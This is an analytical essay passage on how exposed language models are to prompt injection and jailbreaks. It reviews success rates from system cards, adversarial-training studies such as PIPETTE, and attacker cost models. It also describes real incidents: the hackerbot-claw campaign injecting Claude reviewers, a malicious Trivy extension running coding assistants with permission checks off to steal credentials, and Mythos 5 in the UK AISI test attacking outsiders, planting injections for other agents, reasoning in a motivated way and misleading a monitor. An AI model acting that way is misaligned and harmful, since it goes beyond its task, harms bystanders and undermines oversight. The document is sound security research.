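The third premise concerns how easy they are to find, and the evidence for it is strong. Models could already help with the search in 2023. When Wei and colleagues asked Claude v1.3 to disguise requests in a form it could understand, the model came up with Base64 on its own. Attackers have improved greatly since then. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that most attacks on agents work with black-box access, which means the attacker doesn't need to see inside the target.

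A search usually takes many attempts, so an owner can make it harder by limiting access. According to figures VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, a single prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. With an independent 17.8% chance on every attempt, the attacker would have succeeded more than 99% of the time within 25 attempts, so some situations were evidently much harder to exploit than others.

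An owner who blocks an attacker after one or two failures would therefore remove much of the danger, but only if the attacker has to practise on the target. An attacker can instead practise on a similar model and rely on the attack also working on the target, or download the target if its weights are public.

Developers can also choose who uses a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Restricting access makes it harder for a malicious user to get dangerous help from Mythos, but it doesn't protect against a malicious web page, because the page's author doesn't need an account.

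That is why the fourth premise matters so much for agents. An agent that reads email has to accept text from strangers, and a model trained on the web learns from text that strangers wrote. The main objection is that good design can separate instructions from data, as CaMeL does. This stops some attacks, but the model is as easy to fool as before, and the design only limits what happens once it has been fooled. The conclusion therefore applies to models, but a well-designed system can be much safer than the model inside it.

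Shahriar and colleagues found that stronger defences for agents consistently took more time and computing power, and that no single strategy did well on all of robustness, coverage, cost and scalability. Developers have fewer ways to keep strangers out of the training data. They can select their suppliers and inspect the data they get, but some poisoned data looks harmless to any inspector.

A separate filter is easier to add. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier for Fable 5 blocks one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. But the classifier is also a trained model, so the same four premises apply to it.

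### Whether training against attacks closes the gap

If finite training leaves gaps, a developer can look for them and train the model on what they find. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) designed an attack for each of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including some that train the model on known attacks. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The new attacks succeeded on more than 90% of test cases against most of the twelve, and the defences based on training did no better than the rest.

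The original tests mostly used a fixed list of attacks, or general methods that weren't adapted to the defence. A model can learn to resist every attack on a list without becoming much harder to attack in other ways. Nasr and colleagues point out that fixed sets of attacks also proved inadequate for training image classifiers. They gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. Their results are therefore a poor guide to how well a defence would work against a casual attacker.

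A larger collection of attacks doesn't necessarily make better training material. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared RL-Hammer and PISmith, two programs that use reinforcement learning to write prompt injections. They ran both against a small Qwen model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked the model at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer did so on 33.39% and collected 4,282. With a small Llama model the programs were much closer, with 1,783 and 1,671 successful attacks.

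The researchers then trained copies of each model on each collection, using either reinforcement learning or supervised learning. They tested every copy on 40 other tasks with three attacks it hadn't seen. The table shows the number of tasks, out of 40, that the most successful attack hijacked.

| Model and type of training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
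| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen, supervised learning | 6 | 5 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama, supervised learning | 6 | 8 |

In three of the four comparisons, the agent trained on the larger collection of attacks was easier to hijack. But two of those differences are only one or two tasks, which could easily be chance, so the evidence comes mostly from the first row. The collections also differed in more than size, because they came from different programs. And the agents trained on more attacks were no easier to hijack than agents with no such training. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against the untrained Qwen model.

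The explanation He and colleagues give is that an attacking program tends to find one trick that works and repeat it in different words. Both programs have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. To measure variety of method, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, and reduced these descriptions to a list of basic strategies. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the strategies found so far could explain attacks from another source. For RL-Hammer's attacks on Qwen, this score levelled off early at about 0.20, so most of the later attacks probably added little.

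Their own system, PIPETTE, gives the attacking program an additional reward for each successful attack:

extra reward = 1 − (how well known strategies explain the attack)

Failed attacks get no extra reward, and attacks that repeat a familiar trick get almost none. The score on unfamiliar attacks rose to about 0.60 for Qwen. PIPETTE also trains the agent to check its actions against the user's request. Across three models, attackers that kept rewriting their injections for around 250 attempts succeeded on at most 10% of the same 40 tasks.

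This agrees with OpenAI's finding that GPT-Red's attacks became more varied once it trained against a varied group of targets. Variety seems to matter more than quantity, but PIPETTE made two changes at once, so better attacks may not explain all of the improvement.

Training a model to resist attacks can also make it less useful. The Llama agent completed 40.2% of 97 ordinary tasks before supervised training on the attacks, but only about 16% afterwards. This makes its low hijacking rate less impressive, because an agent that gives up easily is hard to hijack. PIPETTE avoided this drop with Qwen, which completed 61.9% of the ordinary tasks before training and 65.0% after.

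### Injection rates in developers' reports

Recent commercial models resist prompt injection better than their predecessors. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was clearly more robust than Sonnet 4.6. It also reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a test by the security company Gray Swan. In September, Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test in its system card.

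Some of the rates are very low. Digital Applied (2026), a company that summarised the system card for Fable 5, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts at each scenario. Even 0.41% isn't negligible if it is the share of single attempts that succeed. With 200 independent attempts, an attacker would succeed at least once with a probability of

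1 − (1 − 0.0041)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.56

The true figure is probably lower, because successful attacks tend to cluster in the weakest scenarios, as they evidently did with Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 resisted every injection in the coding test that VentureBeat described, but some injections succeeded against the later Opus 4.8. Either the tests had changed or the newer model was weaker, so rates from different reports don't form a reliable trend.

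A model's failure rate also varies with how the attack reaches it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely fails when an attack comes through the chat but fails more often when it comes through tools and outside content. The second route is more worrying because it is the one strangers can use.

Training has therefore considerably reduced models' exposure to manipulation without eliminating it. OpenAI gave its Atlas browser an adversarially trained model in December 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reports that the company still considered prompt injection unlikely to disappear soon.

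### Exposed compared with what?

Attackers exploit bugs in hand-written software and people who fall for scams, as well as learned behaviour in models. *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026) reports that OpenAI has come to see prompt injection as something like social engineering, in which an attacker manipulates a company's employees. This doesn't refute the argument, because a model can be exposed even if everything else is too. But anyone deciding whether to use a model needs to know whether it is more exposed than the alternative.

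A model is usually more exposed than an ordinary program that can do the same job. Replacing a payroll program with an agent, for example, adds a new weakness and removes few of the old ones, because the agent still runs on ordinary software that may have bugs.

Many jobs given to agents have no such alternative. Hand-written rules can't answer a varied inbox well, so the choice is between an agent, a person and leaving the work undone. That choice depends on how many messages each would handle as well as on their error rates. Suppose a clerk falls for one in 100 fraudulent messages and receives ten a day, while an agent falls for one in 1,000 but receives 1,000 a day. The clerk makes one mistake every ten days and the agent makes one every day. A company that would otherwise hire 100 clerks should still prefer the agent on this measure, because the clerks would make ten mistakes a day between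 them.

Attackers also have advantages against a model that they lack against a person. A clerk who receives 200 versions of the same odd request will become suspicious and warn colleagues. An agent often starts each task with no memory of the last, so the attacker can keep trying. A trick that works on one copy of the agent will also probably work on all the others. But a developer who discovers the trick can update every copy at once.

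A fair comparison would give people and agents the same attacks, workload and permissions. Permissions may matter most, because they are the easiest to change. An agent that can prepare a payment but not send it is safer than a clerk who can do both, even if the agent is easier to fool.

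## From laboratory demonstrations to attacks in the world

A model can be exposed without anyone ever attacking it. In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the target, set the rules and paid the bills, and the same attack might not be worth anyone else's trouble. A demonstration becomes a practical threat when five conditions hold:

1. Access: the attacker can reach the target, or something the target reads or learns from.
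2. Survival: the attack still works outside the test, where it has to get past real cameras, filters, permissions and people.
3. Motive: a person wants the result, or an AI system's task pushes it towards the result.
4. Payoff: the result is worth more than the attack costs.
5. No easier route: nothing simpler would get the attacker the same thing.

Laboratory work mostly provides evidence about access and survival, and often about only part of each. An outsider could have launched Lisichkin's attack on Google's agents, for example, but a maintainer would still have had to accept the malicious code.

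### What an attack has to earn

Suppose each try costs the attacker c, a success is worth v, and a share p of tries succeed. The attack makes money on average if

p × v > c, which means p > c / v

If an AI can make each attempt for $0.10 and a success earns $500, the attack is profitable when more than 1 attempt in 5,000 works. A defence that stops 99.9% of attempts still leaves the attacker a profit, because 1,000 attempts cost $100 and the one that gets through earns $500. If a person had to write each attempt, at a cost of $20, more than 1 in 25 would have to work to make a profit.

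Success rates against leading models have been well above that threshold. In *When an AI agent came knocking*, a report from the software company Datadog, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts at a prompt injection has a 21.7% chance of succeeding at least once against Claude Opus 4.6. At the prices above, those attempts would cost $10 and bring in an average of at least $108.50. The chance was 40.7% for the older Sonnet 4.5, and 58.4% in only ten attempts for the small Haiku 4.5. When a success rate covers many attempts, the cost must include all of them. Mistaking a pooled figure such as Hagendorff and colleagues' 97.14% for p would therefore make almost any attack look profitable.

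The calculation changes if failures are expensive. If each failed try also loses the attacker an amount d, the threshold becomes

p > (c + d) / (v + d)

If d is $5, perhaps the cost of replacing a blocked account, the attack has to work about once in 99 tries. Blocking the attacker after every failure raises the required success rate about fiftyfold without making the model harder to fool.

An attack can also be profitable but earn less than another attack. Suppose an injection costs $0.10 per try and works once in 2,500 tries, bringing in an average of $0.20 per try. If an ordinary scam email costs the same but works once in 500 tries, bringing in an average of $1, an attacker with limited time will send the emails.

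### The sceptics' case

Sceptics have long argued that real attackers have easier routes. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, including Goodfellow, who had introduced the fast gradient sign method, made this case in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They objected that most papers on defences studied an abstract game unconnected to any particular security problem. In that game, the attacker receives a picture and may change it only imperceptibly, a limit few real attackers face. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over. Someone who uploads banned pictures can crop them or choose others, as long as people can still see what they show.

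*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese et al., 2022) compares research with practice. One of its cases concerns a commercial detector that had learned to recognise phishing pages by their appearance. These pages imitate a company's website to steal passwords, and the people behind them used simple tricks that required no calculation, such as blurring or cropping the company's logo.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested published attacks on the systems that commercial cars use to read road signs. Some attacks worked every time against one function of one system, but they didn't generalise well, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so an attacker who wants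 to hide a sign has to fool the system during the car's whole approach. If an altered sign had an independent 90% chance of escaping detection at each of 20 looks, it would stay hidden throughout only about 12% of the time. Memory would help an attack meant to make a car detect a sign that isn't there, because one false detection could be enough.

The sceptics are right about attacks that depend on small, calculated changes, at least where the attacker could do something cruder. Their argument is weaker for language models, because the attacks researchers study are often the crude ones. Writing a prompt injection, for example, requires no gradients or special equipment.

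### Crimes that already meet the conditions

AI-generated faces and voices meet the conditions most clearly. Many banks and lenders let customers prove their identity by showing their face to a phone camera, and a trained model compares the face with an identity document. A thief with a stolen document has a motive to fake the matching face.

In 2023 Hong Kong police described a group that had used eight stolen identity cards for 90 loan applications and 54 bank account registrations. On at least 20 occasions the group used generated faces to fool facial recognition. In November 2024 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network warned that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023. It also said that criminals had opened accounts with identities they had probably made with generative AI, and had laundered money through those accounts. These reports show that the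 crime exists and sometimes works, but they don't give a success rate, and banks can't report the fakes they failed to notice.

There is less public evidence of attacks using synthetic voices. In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own Lloyds Bank account with a synthetic copy of his voice, but this was a demonstration.

Fraud that uses a generated face meets this subject's three tests, even if a person runs it. An AI system produces the face, the face works because of what the checking model learned, and the bank would reject the result. The fraud also meets the last condition, because the face check exists to stop people who already have a stolen card, and getting past it is the easier route.

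Prompt injections have also turned up outside laboratories, though the early ones were mostly crude. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers on a public website with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise the work. The researchers had a clear motive, and adding the instructions took almost no effort. A month earlier, the security company Check Point had described a piece of malware containing a message meant to make any AI system that analysed it report that the file was harmless. The message failed on both OpenAI models that Check Point tried. People apparently wrote these instructions, so the cases fail the authorship test, but they show that attackers will try to influence a model whose judgement could keep them from getting something they want.

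### How hackerbot-claw got in

In February 2026 a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw began attacking public code projects. It described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, and asked for donations in cryptocurrency. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), written for the security company StepSecurity, was the first report on the attacks. According to Hamsen and colleagues, the account opened 16 pull requests and two issues (GitHub's name for bug reports and requests) and posted eight comments between 27 February and 2 March.

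Most of these attacks exploited workflows, the scripts that a project runs automatically when someone proposes a change or leaves a comment. Some workflows ran a contributor's code with the project's permissions. Others copied the name of a file or a branch (a separate line of work on the code) into a command, so an attacker could put a command in the name. These are ordinary programming mistakes, already well known to security specialists. The attacks that exploited them fail the mechanism test because they didn't depend on a trained model.

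| Target | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go, a list of software | Workflow ran the contributor's code | Code ran and sent out an access token |
| Akri, a cloud-computing project | Workflow ran the contributor's code | Code ran |
| Datadog's infrastructure scanner | Command in a file name | Code ran; the attacker added a harmless change on a new branch |
| Trivy, a security scanner | Workflow ran the contributor's code | Repository taken over, but sources disagree on who did it |
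| Microsoft's AI Discovery Agent | Command in a branch name | Code probably ran |
| RustPython, a programming tool | Command in a branch name | Command started but failed |
| ambient-code's platform | Instructions to an AI code reviewer | Two attempts, both refused |
| Datadog's monitoring agent | Instructions to an AI that sorts issues | Two attempts, both refused |

Sources disagree about the number of break-ins. Sharma's report gives three different counts (at least four, at least six, and five), while InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* gives five of seven. Much of the disagreement comes from three uncertain cases: Trivy, Microsoft and RustPython. Three other break-ins are fairly clear, so the total could be as high as six.

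The Datadog break-in also shows how little time a defender may have. The company's language models, which review every proposed change, raised an alert 33 seconds after the first malicious pull request. By then the workflow had run the hidden command, which happened to fail. A second pull request 18 minutes later succeeded. Ordinary security limited the damage, because the workflow couldn't change the main version of the code or approve pull requests, and it had no important secrets to steal.

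### Four attempts on Claude

The ambient-code project used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to review pull requests. Claude Code treats a particular file in a project as trusted instructions. An attacker submitted a pull request that replaced the contents of that file with instructions to deface the project's front page, save the change and post a false approval. The workflow loaded the new version before the review began, so Claude received the attacker's instructions as if they were the project's own.

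Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the attack, refused the attacker's instructions and warned the maintainers. *Hackerbot-Claw*, an analysis from Pillar Security (Cohen, 2026), reports that this took 82 seconds. Twelve minutes later the attacker tried again, presenting the instructions as a policy for keeping the project consistent. Claude refused again, in a review that cost $0.39.

The day before, the account had made two attempts on a Claude model that read new issues at Datadog and assigned them to teams. In one issue, the account told the model to label every open issue with the attacker's name, and in the other, to change the list of people responsible for the code. Claude ignored both instructions. The attacker had evidently studied the set-up, because the issues included text meant to cancel specific rules in the model's system prompt.

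Claude's four refusals are a small sample, although Sharma calls its detection the only defence that held and Cohen makes much the same point. An attack that worked one time in five would have a 41% chance of failing four times in a row, and at $0.10 a try an attacker could afford thousands more attempts. The attempts were also fairly conspicuous, and a patient attacker would probably have rehearsed on a copy of the model first.

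Both projects had a second barrier. At ambient-code, Claude could read pull requests and comment on them but couldn't edit files, so it could not have defaced the front page even if it had obeyed. It could still have posted the false approval. Datadog's model had no access to sensitive secrets.

### Who was behind the account

Sharma describes hackerbot-claw as an autonomous bot. According to Cohen's summary, it very probably did operate autonomously, but according to the analysis, a person used a language model to carry out the attacks. The person chose the targets and general techniques, according to this analysis, and the model wrote the attacks and quickly revised them.

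The timing supports the involvement of both automation and a person. The account uploaded its first change to a project 11 seconds after copying it, which is too fast for someone working by hand. Somebody also started the account's own workflow manually ten times, in four sessions that fit a person's working hours. About half an hour after the theft of Trivy's token, the account began updating its public profile much less often, possibly because the person running it had become worried about attention.

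The attempts pass the authorship test if a model wrote or adapted the instructions to Claude, even with a person in charge. It seems likely that a model did, but this isn't certain because the claim about Opus 4.5 comes from the attacker. This may be the first public case of one language-model agent trying to hijack another in a working project. InfoQ calls it the first documented AI-on-AI attack, but people had been using generated faces to fool facial recognition for years.

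The campaign is strong evidence that attackers can get access. Any GitHub user could put text in front of these Claude models, and ambient-code had ignored Anthropic's advice and switched off a check that would have kept strangers out. The campaign is also evidence against such attacks surviving on real systems, where all four attempts failed. The motive is unclear. The donation wallets never received anything, and much of what the account did looks like showing off. The campaign also supports the sceptics' point that attackers have easier routes, since this attacker tried to manipulate AI systems but succeeded through careless scripts.

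### Turning developers' own assistants against them

The attack on Trivy led to a more serious attempt to manipulate AI systems. Whoever took over Trivy also obtained the credentials for publishing its extension for a popular code editor, and released a malicious version. When a developer opened a project, the extension quietly tried to start five AI coding assistants, including Claude, Codex and Gemini, with their permission checks turned off. It gave them about 2,000 words of instructions, disguised as a forensic investigation, to collect passwords, keys and financial data and send them out. The instructions described this as a legal duty.

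A shorter second version told the assistant to save what it found in a new repository under the developer's own GitHub account. The traffic would have looked like the developer's normal work, which was an advantage over conventional malware.

The extension started each assistant with the instructions as its opening request, so they appeared to come from the developer. That made the attack slightly different from a prompt injection. Training a model to distrust instructions in documents wouldn't help, because the model would have to recognise that the request itself was harmful, as with a jailbreak. The attack also required malicious code to be running on the developer's computer already. The attacker could then have searched for passwords with an ordinary program, but using the assistant saved some programming and disguised the attack.

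Robert says in *trivy github repository wiped by ai bot* that the extension was available for about 34 hours. Nobody has found a public repository like the one the second version would have created. Either that version had no victims or the stolen data left by another route, so the attack's success rate is unknown.

It is also unclear whether hackerbot-claw was responsible. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (ramimac, 2026), by a researcher at the security company Wiz, calls that claim false and attributes the theft of Trivy's token to another account, MegaGame10418. It quotes a review by Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, that found hackerbot-claw's behaviour differed from the other activity. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* quotes one of Trivy's maintainers, who had studied the project's logs and thought the two accounts probably belonged to the same attacker. Aqua's formal review probably deserves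 more weight than a maintainer's comment, but one person could have run two accounts with different tools. It is not known whether a model or a person wrote the instructions in the extension, so the case may also fail the authorship test.

Even so, the extension meets the motive condition better than the attempts on Claude's reviewers do. Stolen passwords and keys have obvious value, and the attacker needed to write the instructions only once to reach every developer who installed the extension.

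### What happened in the UK institute's test

A person probably chose hackerbot-claw's targets, but in July 2026 agents chose targets that nobody had wanted them to attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising hacking. Each agent had to solve a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs.

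AISI deliberately made the conditions permissive. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking. It had no system for monitoring the agents' actions in real time, and it hadn't told them not to deceive outsiders. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

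Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that these are counts, not rates, since most of the actions came from one agent and the two models may not have faced the same conditions. Counting runs instead of actions is somewhat fairer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 runs (3%).

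The agent behind most of the actions had concluded that an unrelated developer's software was connected to the exercise. It mainly tried to deceive people, but several of its attempts targeted AI systems. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, it hid an injection for the developer's Claude Code agent in an issue on one of the developer's projects. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that describes another attempt, in which the agent posed as an automated bot and posted a message to tell the next AI agent that the malicious change was approved and waiting to be merged. The agent also sent people files intended for them or their AI coding tools to run.

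None of this worked. A student, Sinan Can Demir, discovered the hidden instructions while investigating the agent's malicious pull request, and the developer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It isn't clear whether any coding assistant read the issue, so the outcome is poor evidence of how well assistants resist such attacks.

Another approach to AI systems did work, but it offered them help rather than tricking them. One agent left public messages for other agents attempting the same challenge, proposing that they cooperate and explaining how to reuse accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used these. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* reports that one of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions was to use a GitHub token that another agent had left.

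Whether this counts as an attack is debatable. An AI system wrote the messages, they relied on how other models had learned to respond to text, and AISI didn't want its test subjects sharing accounts. But the models that read them already had the same goal and may have needed no persuading. If the messages were an attack, they were the only one in the incident known to have changed another AI system's behaviour. They also suggest that an agent with the same task as its target has an advantage over a hostile stranger.

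### When the attacker doesn't count the cost

AISI urges caution in interpreting the incident because it saw only a few events, under unusual conditions, and can't say how likely they would be elsewhere. It has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing, and it couldn't establish how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. AISI still describes the behaviour as possible, sustained and new.

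Willison finds it less surprising, because AISI had removed the filters and connected the agents to the internet. Risky Bulletin says much the same of the social engineering, because reports on professional security tests often describe it and the models presumably learned from those reports. Both are probably right that the set-up made trouble likely. But companies with access to models like Mythos use them for security work with fewer restrictions, so the test conditions matter less for them than for other customers.

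The incident does not fit the five conditions well. The agent had access, since anyone with an account can open an issue on a public project. A difficult assignment was enough to give it a motive, without a criminal or a hostile government. The sceptics also rely on payoff and the lack of an easier route, but neither condition restrained the agent much. Its plan rested on a mistake, so even a successful injection would not have given it access to the simulated network. It pursued the plan for more than 34 hours while AISI paid for the computing.

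The cost calculation assumes an attacker who compares costs with rewards and stops when the attack isn't profitable. This assumption suits fraudsters, but it poorly fits an agent that spends someone else's money because of a misunderstanding. Such an agent might carry out attacks that no sensible criminal would bother with. Most of these attacks would probably fail for the same reason criminals avoid them, but a failed attack can still harm whoever gets in its way.

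### Whether the behaviour was a one-off

AISI researchers then recreated the incident in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). An agent on a long task periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took Mythos 5's summary from just before it submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue while another program simulated the responses to its actions.

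Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Yet with only about four additions, it said more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. A further section that explicitly told it not to attack reduced attacks to 3 of 25 samples.

When asked whether the developer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the developer was not. For example, it took an instruction file for Claude Code as a sign that the developer was an AI agent, although people who use coding assistants have such files too. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the model continue with the task. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded finishing the task too strongly, but they had no information about that training.

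Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 1% or less for Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5. These figures cover attacks on outsiders' software in general, so they don't measure how often a model would try to manipulate another AI system.

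The low rates for Anthropic's newer models are encouraging but hard to interpret, because those models suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. GPT-6 Astra's high rate is also uncertain, because in 89% of samples it correctly stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated, and it might behave differently if it thought its targets were real.

The models' reasons for stopping also differed. Opus 5 and several others mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped, it was mostly because of practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. Such obstacles would offer less protection as models become better at getting around them.

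Bad reasoning can also mislead the AI systems that developers use to monitor agents. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a separate incident involving Mythos 5. Anthropic found that its monitoring model would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the agent's written reasoning made its actions look justified. This would count as deception only if the agent reasoned that way partly because of the effect on the monitor, and the researchers think a drive to complete the task is the more likely cause. Even without deception, the monitor would have accepted something false because of what another model wrote.
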